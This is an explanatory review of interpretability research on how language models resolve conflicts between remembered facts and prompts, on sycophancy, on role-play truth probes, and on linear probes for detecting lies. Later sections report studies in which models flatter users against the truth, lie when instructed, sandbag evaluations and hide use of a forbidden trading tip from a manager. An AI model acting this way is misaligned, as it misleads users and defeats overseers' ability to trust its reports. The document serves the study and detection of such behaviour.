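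Some or all of that 3.0 could come from the type of fact in the question rather than a memory of France's capital. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which respond to the type of fact and raise many possible answers of that type. If the same heads also added 2.5 to "Madrid", only 0.5 of the 3.0 would be specific to Paris. Measuring a losing answer therefore requires comparing it with other wrong answers as well as with the winner.

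### Why attention weights can mislead

Attention weights are easier to obtain than logit contributions because the model already computes them, but they show only which positions a head attends to. The head's output also depends on its value and output matrices (V and O), so a head can attend strongly to "Rome" and still lower the logit for "Rome".

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Two heads in the last layers strongly favoured the remembered answer, "Apple", over the prompt's answer, "Google". The two heads lowered the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05 respectively, and did little to raise that of "Apple". Both attended mainly to the word "Google", so their attention patterns alone would suggest that they were copying it.

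A similar head in the table above might read "Rome" and subtract 1.5 from its score. "Rome" would then score 2.7 and "Paris" 3.0, so the model would answer "Paris" even though nothing had strengthened the remembered answer.

Many heads also put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, which hides how they treat the rest of the prompt. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason not to rely on attention weights. The weights can still be informative when researchers already know what a head does. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two heads that pass a country's name to the final position. Their attention to the name had correlations of 0.77 and 0.90 with how strongly they wrote it.

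### Removing and replacing parts

Logit attribution counts only what a head writes directly into the final sum, so it can miss an early-layer head that matters because a later head uses its output. Researchers test for both direct and indirect effects by intervening on the model and running it again.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero. If the model then switches from "Rome" to "Paris", the component helped cause the first answer. But zero may be far from anything the component normally produces, and *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) warns that zeroing the output can damage the model for unrelated reasons. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts disrupts the model less.

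Patching replaces the output with one from a different prompt. Jin and colleagues used a form called path patching to score each head's support for the prompt's answer:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is Rome" and the question, and save the output of every head.
2. Run it again with a meaningless placeholder instead of "Rome", and save the outputs again.
3. Return to the first prompt, hold every head at its output from step 1, and give only the head under study its output from step 2.
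4. Measure how far the probability of "Rome" falls relative to "Paris".

Holding the other heads fixed isolates the effect of one head. It also prevents the others from compensating for the change, as they might if a researcher simply removed that head.

### The first memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make almost 63,000 prompts with false capitals. In Pythia-1.4B they found one head, the seventh in layer 15, that strongly favoured the remembered city. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86% and cut the share of remembered answers from 43% to 4%. The negative multiplier made the head suppress the remembered city, so the result overstates the effect of removing the head. Strengthening the head was much less effective, raising the share of remembered answers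 only to 50%.

The same intervention failed on a dataset with more varied facts, where it reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones. Yu and colleagues examined the head's weights and found that it mostly promotes words related to geography, which makes it a poor candidate for a general signal of what the model believes.

Jin and colleagues found more heads of both kinds, mostly in the middle and late layers. They also blocked the final position of GPT-2 XL from reading parts of the prompt. When the model was answering from memory, hiding the false capital made the remembered answer more likely, but hiding the country's name in the false sentence made that answer less likely. The model was therefore retrieving the true capital partly from the country's name in that sentence.

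They then removed the heads that promoted the answer from the undesired source, in eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Removing context heads raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads chosen using facts about capitals also worked on other facts, though the effect was smaller. In GPT-2 XL, removing context heads raised remembered answers from 59% to 98% on capitals, but only from 37% to 51% on a dataset about countries.

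Ortu and colleagues needed even smaller changes. GPT-2 small gave the remembered answer in only 4% of their 10,000 prompts. Multiplying two attention weights by five, so that the two suppressing heads attended more strongly to the false answer, raised the share to 50%. Changing three weights in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. The multiplied weights can exceed 1, which never happens in normal use, so these results show only what the heads can do. Removing both heads from GPT-2 cut its remembered answers from 4.1% to 0.7%, which is better evidence that the model relies on them.

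Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They found that GPT-2 gave the true answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts even without the false statement, so many of the prompts did not create the intended conflict. The main results held after they removed these cases, but depended heavily on the wording. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2's remembered answers rose from 5% to 50% without any intervention.

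The intervention's effect also depended on the prompt's topic. Over half of the original prompts were about vehicles or electronics, whose names often include the maker, as in "Honda Aviator". On most other topics, GPT-2 still usually repeated the false answer after the intervention. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found that switching off the one head that most favoured the prompt's answer, or strengthening two that favoured the remembered one, raised the share of remembered answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the method missed this model's specialised heads or the function is spread across many more of them.

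### Right answers that later layers override

Halawi and colleagues studied a different conflict, in which the prompt contains false examples instead of a false fact. They gave eleven models up to 40 classification examples with consistently wrong labels, such as film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped, followed by a new one to classify. To see how the answer developed, they used the "logit lens", which multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the output matrix as if that layer were the last.

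In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were correct or incorrect. Beyond a certain depth, accuracy kept improving with correct examples but fell with incorrect ones. In GPT-J, this split began between layers 13 and 14 for nearly all datasets. The model was often closer to the right answer halfway through its layers than at the end.

The logit lens is a stricter test than a probe because it detects an answer only if the answer already lies along the direction that the model uses for output, whereas a probe can use any direction in the activations. The logit lens can therefore miss information, especially in early layers, where a model may store an answer in a form that later layers have yet to convert.

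To find the cause of the decline, Halawi and colleagues removed either the attention heads or the feed-forward blocks from the late layers. The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | False examples, full model | Late heads removed | Late feed-forward blocks removed | Correct examples, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 54.2% |
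| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.7% |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to the false examples. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, removing them made no difference, although some earlier layers still gave better answers than the last.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to five GPT-J heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. On a toy task, these heads raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's, while the difference for random heads was close to zero. Removing the five heads reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones by 38.9% on average.

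A model that sees 40 reviews with swapped labels could reasonably infer that the task is to swap them. Then the middle layers would hold the usual label and the late layers would apply the new rule, and neither would involve a false belief. The experiment shows that the usual answer can be readable before the final one replaces it, but not that the model represents the final one as false.

### Heads whose role depends on the prompt

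The early studies suggested that some heads carry the remembered answer and others carry the prompt's answer. Two studies from 2025 that used newer models or longer passages reach different conclusions about how distinct the two groups are.

Kahardipraja and colleagues studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their attribution method starts from the answer's logit and works backwards through the layers, dividing credit among the components that produced it, so unlike basic logit attribution it also credits heads that act through later layers. They ran it on questions with a passage containing a false answer, which forced the models to use the prompt, and on questions with no passage, which forced them to use memory. They ranked the heads by how much their credit rose with a passage, and called the top 100 "in-context heads" and the bottom 100 "parametric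 heads".

In Llama, removing 20 heads of the type needed for a task cut performance by 14 to 64%, depending on the test. Removing random heads had almost no effect. The chosen heads also mattered on a second set of questions that was not used to select them. Removing 20 in-context heads did about as much damage as removing 100 heads chosen by their attention weights, which is further evidence that attention weights are a poor way to identify important heads.

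Some in-context heads, called "task heads", read the question, and others, called "retrieval heads", copy the answer from the passage. Removing in-context heads therefore hurt Llama's performance even when there was no passage, because the model still had to read the question. In one test, the researchers saved the outputs of Llama's task heads for a question and inserted them while the model read a biography with no question attached. Llama answered the missing question with a score of 95 out of 100, compared with 18 with random heads. Outputs of the parametric heads carried facts about one person into answers about another, though less reliably, with a score of 39 compared with 7.

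The selection method would produce two groups of 100 heads even if most heads did some of both jobs. Kahardipraja and colleagues acknowledge that some heads in the middle of the ranking are not specialised. They also counted only positive contributions, so their map omits the kind of suppression that Ortu and colleagues found.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, challenge the division more directly. They removed individual heads from Gemma 2B when the prompt gave a false answer about a capital city, either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph arguing for it. The table lists the four heads whose removal had the largest effect with single sentences, and shows how much removing each one changed the probability of the false answer.

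| Head removed | Single false sentence | Persuasive paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The last two heads suppressed the false answer in the first case and promoted it in the second, so a label such as "memory head" can be right for one prompt and wrong for another.

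Li and colleagues call this superposition and describe such heads as contributing to memory and context at the same time. The removal experiment shows something narrower, which is that a head can change roles between prompts. The case for both signals being in one head comes mainly from a mathematical model, a two-layer transformer that learns to recall facts and to copy repeated patterns. A single head in its second layer can do both. When the tasks conflict, the head produces the remembered answer if

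exp(C₁)·C₃ < exp(C₂)·C₄

and the prompt's answer otherwise. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the prompt's answer and to the subject of the remembered fact, while C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it writes each answer. Let C₁ = 1, C₂ = 0.5, C₃ = 1 and C₄ = 2. The left side is then 2.7 and the right side 3.3, so the head gives the remembered answer despite attending more to the prompt's.

In the mathematical model, these strengths depend partly on how often each task appears in training. This fits models' tendency to keep remembered answers about common subjects, which Yu and colleagues also found with capitals. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues likewise describe models as relying on memory for facts they hold with high confidence and on the prompt for less familiar ones.

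Interventions are also unpredictable because heads change roles. With persuasive paragraphs, removing Gemma's best single component raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Each removal changes what later heads receive, which can reverse those heads' effect. Li and colleagues therefore run the model twice, saving the outputs of selected heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. On six kinds of fact, their method raised Gemma's average accuracy after persuasive paragraphs from 0.2% to 73.4%, while the pruning method of Jin and colleagues reached 42.4%.

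### Whether the losing answer survives

The recovery from 0.2% to 73.4% shows that Gemma could still produce the remembered answer after reading a persuasive paragraph. But the intervention may have caused the model to retrieve that answer, as the changed instructions may have done in Jeripity Venkata's experiment.

*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* looked for the competing answers in unmodified processing. The researchers marked the name of interest with special tokens and trained a small add-on to the model to process the markers, because an ordinary probe detects a property fixed in advance and cannot test for a new name in each question. They report that distinct sets of heads move remembered and prompt-derived knowledge between tokens, and that conflicting knowledge keeps a "residual presence" across the layers.

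This supports the claim that the losing answer persists, but the claim that a stronger signal outweighs it is an inference. The study found that knowledge builds up across layers when several sources agree, and that the amount of build-up determines its influence on the output. The larger of two conflicting signals probably wins in the same way, as in the example with 3.0 and 4.2, but conflict is a different situation from agreement. An add-on with its own training may also help find the answer, although the researchers first checked that it could accurately detect information about arbitrary names.

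The finding of distinct routes seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but both could be right if a head carries only one kind of knowledge on a given prompt and can carry the other kind on another. Testing this would require tracing the same heads in both single-sentence and paragraph conflicts.

### Neurons that restrain copying

Other components also affect the balance between the prompt's answer and the remembered answer. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied "entropy neurons", units in the last feed-forward block that write mostly in directions the output matrix nearly ignores. These neurons change how spread out the model's probabilities are but have little effect on which tokens rank highest. Earlier work had suggested that they also suppress copying from the prompt.

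Tighidet and colleagues replaced the activity of entropy neurons with its average and compared the effect with that of doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons. In Phi-1.5, a model with about a billion parameters, they selected 12 entropy neurons. One prompt falsely stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese. The model originally completed "Kentucky's official language is" with "English", but after the change it answered "Japanese".

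The entropy neurons changed only 0.4% of Phi-1.5's remembered answers to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Of the answers that had matched neither the prompt's answer nor the remembered one, 2.5% changed to the prompt's answer in Phi-1.5, compared with 0.3% for random neurons, and 6.2% did in Llama 3 8B. The entropy neurons changed more answers than about 99% of the random sets did in these two models and GPT-2, but more than only 91 to 93% of them in Mistral 7B and Pythia-1.4B.

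Entropy neurons therefore seem to restrain copying, but only slightly. The small effect is unsurprising, because the models always chose their top-ranked token and these neurons rarely change the ranking. The study covered only the last layer, so it didn't test whether neurons in earlier layers have a stronger effect.

### The same competition in harmless tasks

Suppose a user writes, "In my novel, the capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France in the novel?" The right answer is "Rome". The heads might still add 3.0 to "Paris" and 4.2 to "Rome", the same amounts as if the model were misleading someone about geography. A model normally recalls facts about France when it reads the word "France", so the 3.0 for "Paris" shows only that the model recalled the real capital.

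The word "Redefine" in Ortu and colleagues' prompts can be read as an instruction to accept the new fact, in which case a model that answers "Google" is following instructions. Dotsinski and colleagues tested this by replacing the word. GPT-2 gave the remembered answer 5.0% of the time after "Redefine", 3.4% after "Fact Check" and 6.4% after "Assess". Since the opening word made little difference, GPT-2 was probably continuing a pattern when it repeated the false statement, rather than obeying or deceiving.

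Larger models can also favour the prompt over what they remember. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, found that models suppress their own knowledge whenever the prompt supplies a text, even if the text is irrelevant or only adds to what they know. Suppression is therefore common without any concealment.

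### From one-word answers to longer ones

Some of these results extend beyond single sentences. Jin and colleagues rewrote their false statements as short documents and found that the same heads still controlled the answer. In GPT-2 XL, removing the context heads raised the share of remembered answers from 47% to 93%. Kahardipraja and colleagues used real passages and models that often reply in full sentences. A probe on the output of their retrieval heads distinguished answers taken from the prompt from remembered ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94. But the heads they had found with questions did not transfer to translation, so they had to identify a separate set of 15 for that task.

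Logit attribution is also harder to apply to longer answers than to the short prompts. It compares specific tokens, so the researcher must know in advance what the competing answers are and where in the text the model chooses between them. In a paragraph of medical advice, the choice may be spread over several sentences, or the model may mention both options and qualify each. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) addresses part of this problem by tracking how memory and context jointly shape each token of a written explanation.

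Answers from memory also become harder to distinguish from answers copied from the prompt as the response gets longer, because each word the model writes becomes part of the text it reads next. Once it has recalled "Paris" from memory and written it, its copying heads can supply "Paris" in the following sentence. Jin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave GPT-2 XL both the true and the false capital in the prompt. The model chose the true one 97.6% of the time, but it copied the name from the prompt instead of retrieving it from memory.

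## Internal readings when pressure or a role changes the answer

A language model may also change its answer because a user insists on a wrong one, or because the prompt gives it a character to play. Researchers can compare a probe's truth readings with and without the pressure or role. If the reading still favours the original answer, it disagrees with the stated one, and a detector could use that disagreement. If the reading changes with the answer, either the model has accepted the new claim or the probe is tracking what the model is about to say.

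### The layer where a user's opinion takes over

Sycophancy is agreement with a user at the expense of truth. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters for sycophancy, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. They asked each question alone and then again with a sentence endorsing a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, and random guessing would match the user's option a quarter of the time.

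Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer to find where the preference changed. They rescaled the logits of the four options so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. If options A to D had logits of 2, 5, 1 and 4, option D would score (4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.75. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's had a clear lead in the first ten layers. The scores from runs with and without the user's opinion diverged between layers 16 and 19, and the user's answer dominated from about layer 19.

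When the prompt contained an opinion, Llama never developed a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer, so the word "overridden" is misleading if it suggests that the model first settles on the truth and then discards it. In Halawi and colleagues' study of false examples, however, GPT-J was often closer to the right answer halfway through its layers than at the end.

Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between the two conditions. Inserting activations from the plain prompt lowered Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. They made the swap at the last layer, 32, where the activations almost determine the answer, so the result doesn't show where the change began.

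Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found an earlier starting point. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly alone and wrongly after hearing the user's opinion. They then copied the residual stream at the final position from the plain run into the run with the opinion, one layer at a time, and computed

recovery = (margin after patching − margin with opinion) ÷ (margin without opinion − margin with opinion)

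where the margin is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the user's answer. If the margin is 4 without the opinion and −2 with it, and patching one layer brings it to 1, the recovery is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5.

As a control, Chen and colleagues used prompts with no opinion and swapped the labels of two options, which changed the correct letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17, where recovery jumped. With an opinion in the prompt, recovery began to rise around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the final position several layers before the model retrieves an answer there. They found the same order in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

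A group of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. Probes on these heads could decode the user's answer but could not decode the correct one well. Switching off a few of the heads in Llama removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of Llama's ten most influential early heads were the same for quiz questions without lettered options, so the heads do not merely copy a letter. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer.

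The later heads that retrieve answers are less useful for lie detection. They encoded the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion and the user's answer when it did, so a probe on them would match the output both times. The correct answer may still be readable at the position of that option. But if the opinion comes after the options, it cannot affect the activations there, so a probe that reads the correct answer at that position does not show that the model still represents that answer as correct after reading the opinion.

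### Whether the model notices the user's mistake

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models register a user's error even when they agree with it. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they write to the residual stream when a user's opinion is wrong instead of right, then made a second ranking using isolated true and false statements. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements went from 69% to 70%.

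This is good evidence that the heads help Gemma resist a user's wrong opinion, but weaker evidence that Gemma detects the error when it agrees with the user. The ranking averages over prompts with wrong opinions, and Gemma normally resists in 72% of them, so the signal could come mainly from the cases where it resists. Also, if Gemma can still judge statements without these heads, other components must be able to supply the judgement. The same control is uninformative for Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy was no better than guessing (50%) both before and after.

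Pandey also removed the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones. Agreement in Gemma-2-27B rose from 10.5% to 100%, which suggests the model needs this information to disagree. Training against sycophancy seems to leave the information in place. Pandey's training cut sycophancy by 93% in Mistral 7B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B, but the AUROC of probes transferred between factual statements and user opinions changed by less than 0.05.

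These probes reached an AUROC of 0.83 on Gemma, much higher than the roughly 0.55 that Ying and colleagues' truth probes scored on sycophantic lies, but the two scores measure different things. Pandey compared users who were right with users who were wrong, whereas Ying and colleagues counted a lie only when the model switched its answer. A probe can detect that the model represents a user's opinion as wrong without distinguishing sincere from insincere agreement.

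A detector for false agreement may also miss flattery on matters of opinion. Pandey found that some of the heads active for factual errors were also active on contested claims with no factual answer, but wrote in a nearly orthogonal direction. This separation may depend on the model, since *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemma-3-12B represents factual and opinion sycophancy in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B does.

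A model that switches its answer may have been persuaded, in which case the new answer is sincere. Wang and colleagues' other controls offer some evidence against this. A persuaded model should give more weight to a professor's opinion than to a beginner's, but claimed expertise changed agreement by no more than 4.4% in any model, and Llama's activations for the different levels of expertise largely overlapped. Opinions in the first person ("I believe") produced 13.6% more agreement on average than the same opinions in the third person.

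Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, presented false facts to 18 models in 19 styles and found that the source does matter when a user cites one. Appeals to an authority such as the World Factbook were especially persuasive, and reports of what someone's brother believes were especially unconvincing. Both effects are reasonable. But commands to remember the false fact and a tone suited to a small child were also among the most persuasive styles, although neither adds any evidence. Models therefore seem to respond to both evidence and phrasing, and a changed answer alone cannot show which one caused the change.

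### Characters with outdated beliefs

Role-play raises the same question, but researchers first need to know what a character believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) therefore used historical figures. In 1882, Charles Darwin would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light and rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so if a truth probe responds differently to them when a model plays Darwin, their truth value cannot explain the difference.

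For each of 15 characters, Sturgeon and colleagues generated 120 "era-believed" claims like the first and 120 "era-false" claims like the second, on matching topics. They trained truth probes on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements and read the residual stream at the last token of each claim. They ran the main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller replication on Qwen 3 8B.

They induced the characters in four ways:

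- a system prompt describing the person, the period and the limits of their knowledge
- up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, placed in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, which trains the model on responses that follow a written description of the character's worldview, then on self-descriptions in character

For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice. The test used harmful falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities. The table gives the results for Llama on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

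| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says but leaves its representation of truth mostly intact, while emergent misalignment changes both. Character training with the same number of examples had a smaller effect than emergent misalignment, so the amount of training does not explain the difference.

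The order in the table is more reliable than the distances. The 0.28 figure comes from claims about historical evil, where the shift was largest, while scores for neutral claims hardly changed. The 0.12 figure comes from layer 30; at layer 56, the layer used for the misaligned model, it is 0.20. Layer 56 is also the better place to measure, because the original probe ranked chat-formatted statements with an AUROC of 0.92 there and no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Era-believed claims also started with higher scores. They scored 0.43 after fine-tuning on in-character answers, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods.

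The challenge in the third column was "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the kind of pressure that made Chen and colleagues' models abandon correct answers. A model may therefore retract a claim because it is sycophantic or because retracting suits the character it plays, regardless of what it represents as true. In one dialogue from Sturgeon and colleagues, the system prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, and he withdraws the claim about the aether by saying the question is beyond his competence. Still, the models fine-tuned on answers in character defended 65% of the claims that were true both then and now, so neither sycophancy nor character explains the whole gap. The misaligned Llama instead defended 56% of its falsehoods but only 35% of ordinary truths.

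Even a system prompt shifted the probe's scores somewhat. Playing a character lowered the scores of true and false claims alike, but era-believed claims fell by less than era-false ones. At layer 56, this held for all 15 characters, and the difference was 0.86 on the probe's raw scale. To test whether the probe was detecting what the character would say, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate era-believed from era-false claims. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was at right angles to the truth direction, so the model represents truth and era belief separately.

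The shift may come more from a general historical setting than from one person's beliefs. In Llama, biographical facts about the character produced a difference of 0.88, and facts about other historical characters still produced 0.67. In Qwen, only facts about the character himself or herself produced the shift. However, the Llama comparison comes from layer 30, where the probe was unreliable on chat text.

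### A probe that follows the answer without producing it

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models labelled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona, and the truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true". Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations, which reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13%. Removing them should have undone most of the effect if the persona changed the answers by changing what the model represents as true.

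A truth probe at the position of the generated answer correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe's direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Ghosh reports similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when a small fine-tuned add-on supplied the persona.

A simple example shows how a probe can follow the answer this closely and contribute so little to it. Suppose that a persona changes two features of the activations, t along the truth direction and s along some other direction, and that the model answers "true" when

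m = 0.1t + 0.9s

is positive.

| Prompt | t | s | m | m with t removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | −2 | −2 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Scholar of 1500 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

A probe that reads t predicts the answer perfectly. But removing t reduces the persona's effect on m by only 10%, from 4.0 to 3.6, and doesn't change the model's answers. The persona causes both t and s, and the answer depends mostly on s.

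A monitor can be useful even if what it reads doesn't cause the answer. But a lie detector's reading has to differ from the answer when the model lies, and a probe whose correlation with the answer is as high as 0.94 will seldom give such a reading. The correlation could also break if a new prompt or further training changed s without changing t, because the answer would then flip while the reading stayed the same. For the same reason, adjusting t to make the model more honest would have little effect.

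Truth directions can affect answers when the prompt has no persona. In such prompts, Marks and Tegmark changed a model's verdicts by pushing activations along these directions, and Pandey made models more sycophantic by removing one. A persona may influence the answer by a separate route, which could explain Ghosh's different result. Ying and colleagues found several truth directions of different breadth, so the feature that Ghosh's intervention left in place could also carry information about truth in a form that the probes missed. Ghosh tested only linear probes and is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect on answers.

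Ghosh and Sturgeon and colleagues agree more about the probe readings than their conclusions suggest. Both found that a prompt alone moves truth readings towards what the character would accept. Sturgeon and colleagues emphasise that the claims still read as mostly false, whereas Ghosh emphasises that the readings follow the answer. These can both be true, because a reading that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 whenever the model answers "true" would correlate perfectly with the answer without getting close to 1.

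The remaining disagreement probably comes more from where the studies read the activations than from which models they used, since both used Llama and Qwen. Sturgeon and colleagues read the end of the claim, before the model had to say anything about it. Ghosh found that the feature responsible for the persona's effect lies at the position of the answer. Sturgeon and colleagues' results barely changed when they moved the claim from the user's turn to the model's, but that test still measures how the model processes a claim, not how it chooses a verdict. The prompts also differ, since a scholar from 1500 would hold beliefs further from today's than Alan Turing, one of the 15 characters, would. Measuring both positions with the same characters and claims would separate these explanations, but nobody has done so yet.

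### Truthful and untruthful personas

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect truth readings to depend on character. Training text carries no labels for true or false, but it comes from many kinds of author, and truthful authors share features that untruthful ones lack. Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns to infer from a text which kind of author it is continuing, and represents that author as a truthful or an untruthful persona. The persona then controls how truthful the model's own answer is, under this hypothesis.

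Joshi and colleagues support the hypothesis with two observations. A probe can predict from the question, before the model writes anything, whether the answer will be truthful. Fine-tuning a model on true answers also makes it more truthful about unrelated subjects. Learning that blood type does not influence personality teaches a model nothing about the climate, so the improvement must come from something the subjects share. Joshi and colleagues also trained models on artificial arithmetic data, and the models inferred a truthful persona only when the training data had a suitable structure.

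The second observation is more persuasive. A probe that reads only the question might be detecting the question's difficulty, the explanation Kirin tested for. Fine-tuning could also teach a model to answer more carefully without involving a persona.

If the hypothesis is right, a truth probe may partly detect what kind of author the model is imitating. The scholar of 1500 is a difficult case for such a probe because the scholar is sincere but has outdated knowledge. A model imitating the scholar could represent the scholar's false claims as the honest assertions of a reliable speaker. The probe should give a different reading for the same words when the model imitates a known liar.

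Marks, Lindsey and Olah extend the idea to the default assistant in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The answer researchers get from a neutral prompt would then be the Assistant's, and another character in the same model could hold a different one.

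Probes built on the Assistant may also work less well on other characters. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, which affects how well probes for that trait work. This may not hold for truth. Sturgeon and colleagues' truth direction stayed almost the same after fine-tuning on answers in character, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means the same direction), but the similarity was only about 0.58 after emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that a model that contradicts itself across contexts may have adopted different beliefs, so a detector that assumes one fixed belief could mistake the change for a lie.

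## Detecting lies that a model was instructed to tell

A model that plays a scholar from 1500 may be voicing the scholar's sincere beliefs, so its false statements are doubtful examples of lying. To get clearer examples, researchers find questions that a model answers correctly when asked neutrally, then ask them again under a prompt that tells or pushes it to answer falsely. Cooney and colleagues built a test set of about 5,000 responses to quiz questions this way, using 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to keep up the lie if someone challenges it.

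### Training a probe on two instructions

Many later studies retest a detector from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. This detector is trained on the same true statement under two different instructions, whereas a truth probe is trained on true and false statements. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, and Cooney and colleagues describe the training method, with small variations.

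1. Build the pairs. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. After both, the researchers insert the same reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
2. Cut the ending. They drop the last five tokens of the reply, counting the full stop, so that the probe sees "The blue whale is the" and cannot tell whether the statement will turn out true.
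3. Train. They save the residual stream at the remaining tokens of the reply and fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction came before it.
4. Score new responses. The probe gives every token of a response a score, and the average is the score of the response.
5. Set a threshold. The researchers score replies to ordinary requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and place the threshold so that 1% of these replies exceed it.

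Both replies in a pair have the same words, so the probe can use only the changes that the instruction made to the activations. Natarajan and colleagues interpret these changes as the intent to deceive. The changes could also reflect the instruction itself, because the model did not choose the reply.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on responses that Llama 3.3 70B wrote itself. In some tests it played a character with a reason to lie. In another it played a trading agent that had used a forbidden tip and then had to tell its manager whether it had inside information. They also tested sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and at the 1% threshold the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

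### The corrected recall figure

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the reported recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The method calls for averaging each Alpaca reply's token scores and then finding the threshold that 1% of replies exceed. The code instead pooled all the replies' tokens and found the threshold that 1% of tokens exceed. Correcting this lowered recall on the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%. Cooney and colleagues give no corrected figures for the other tests.

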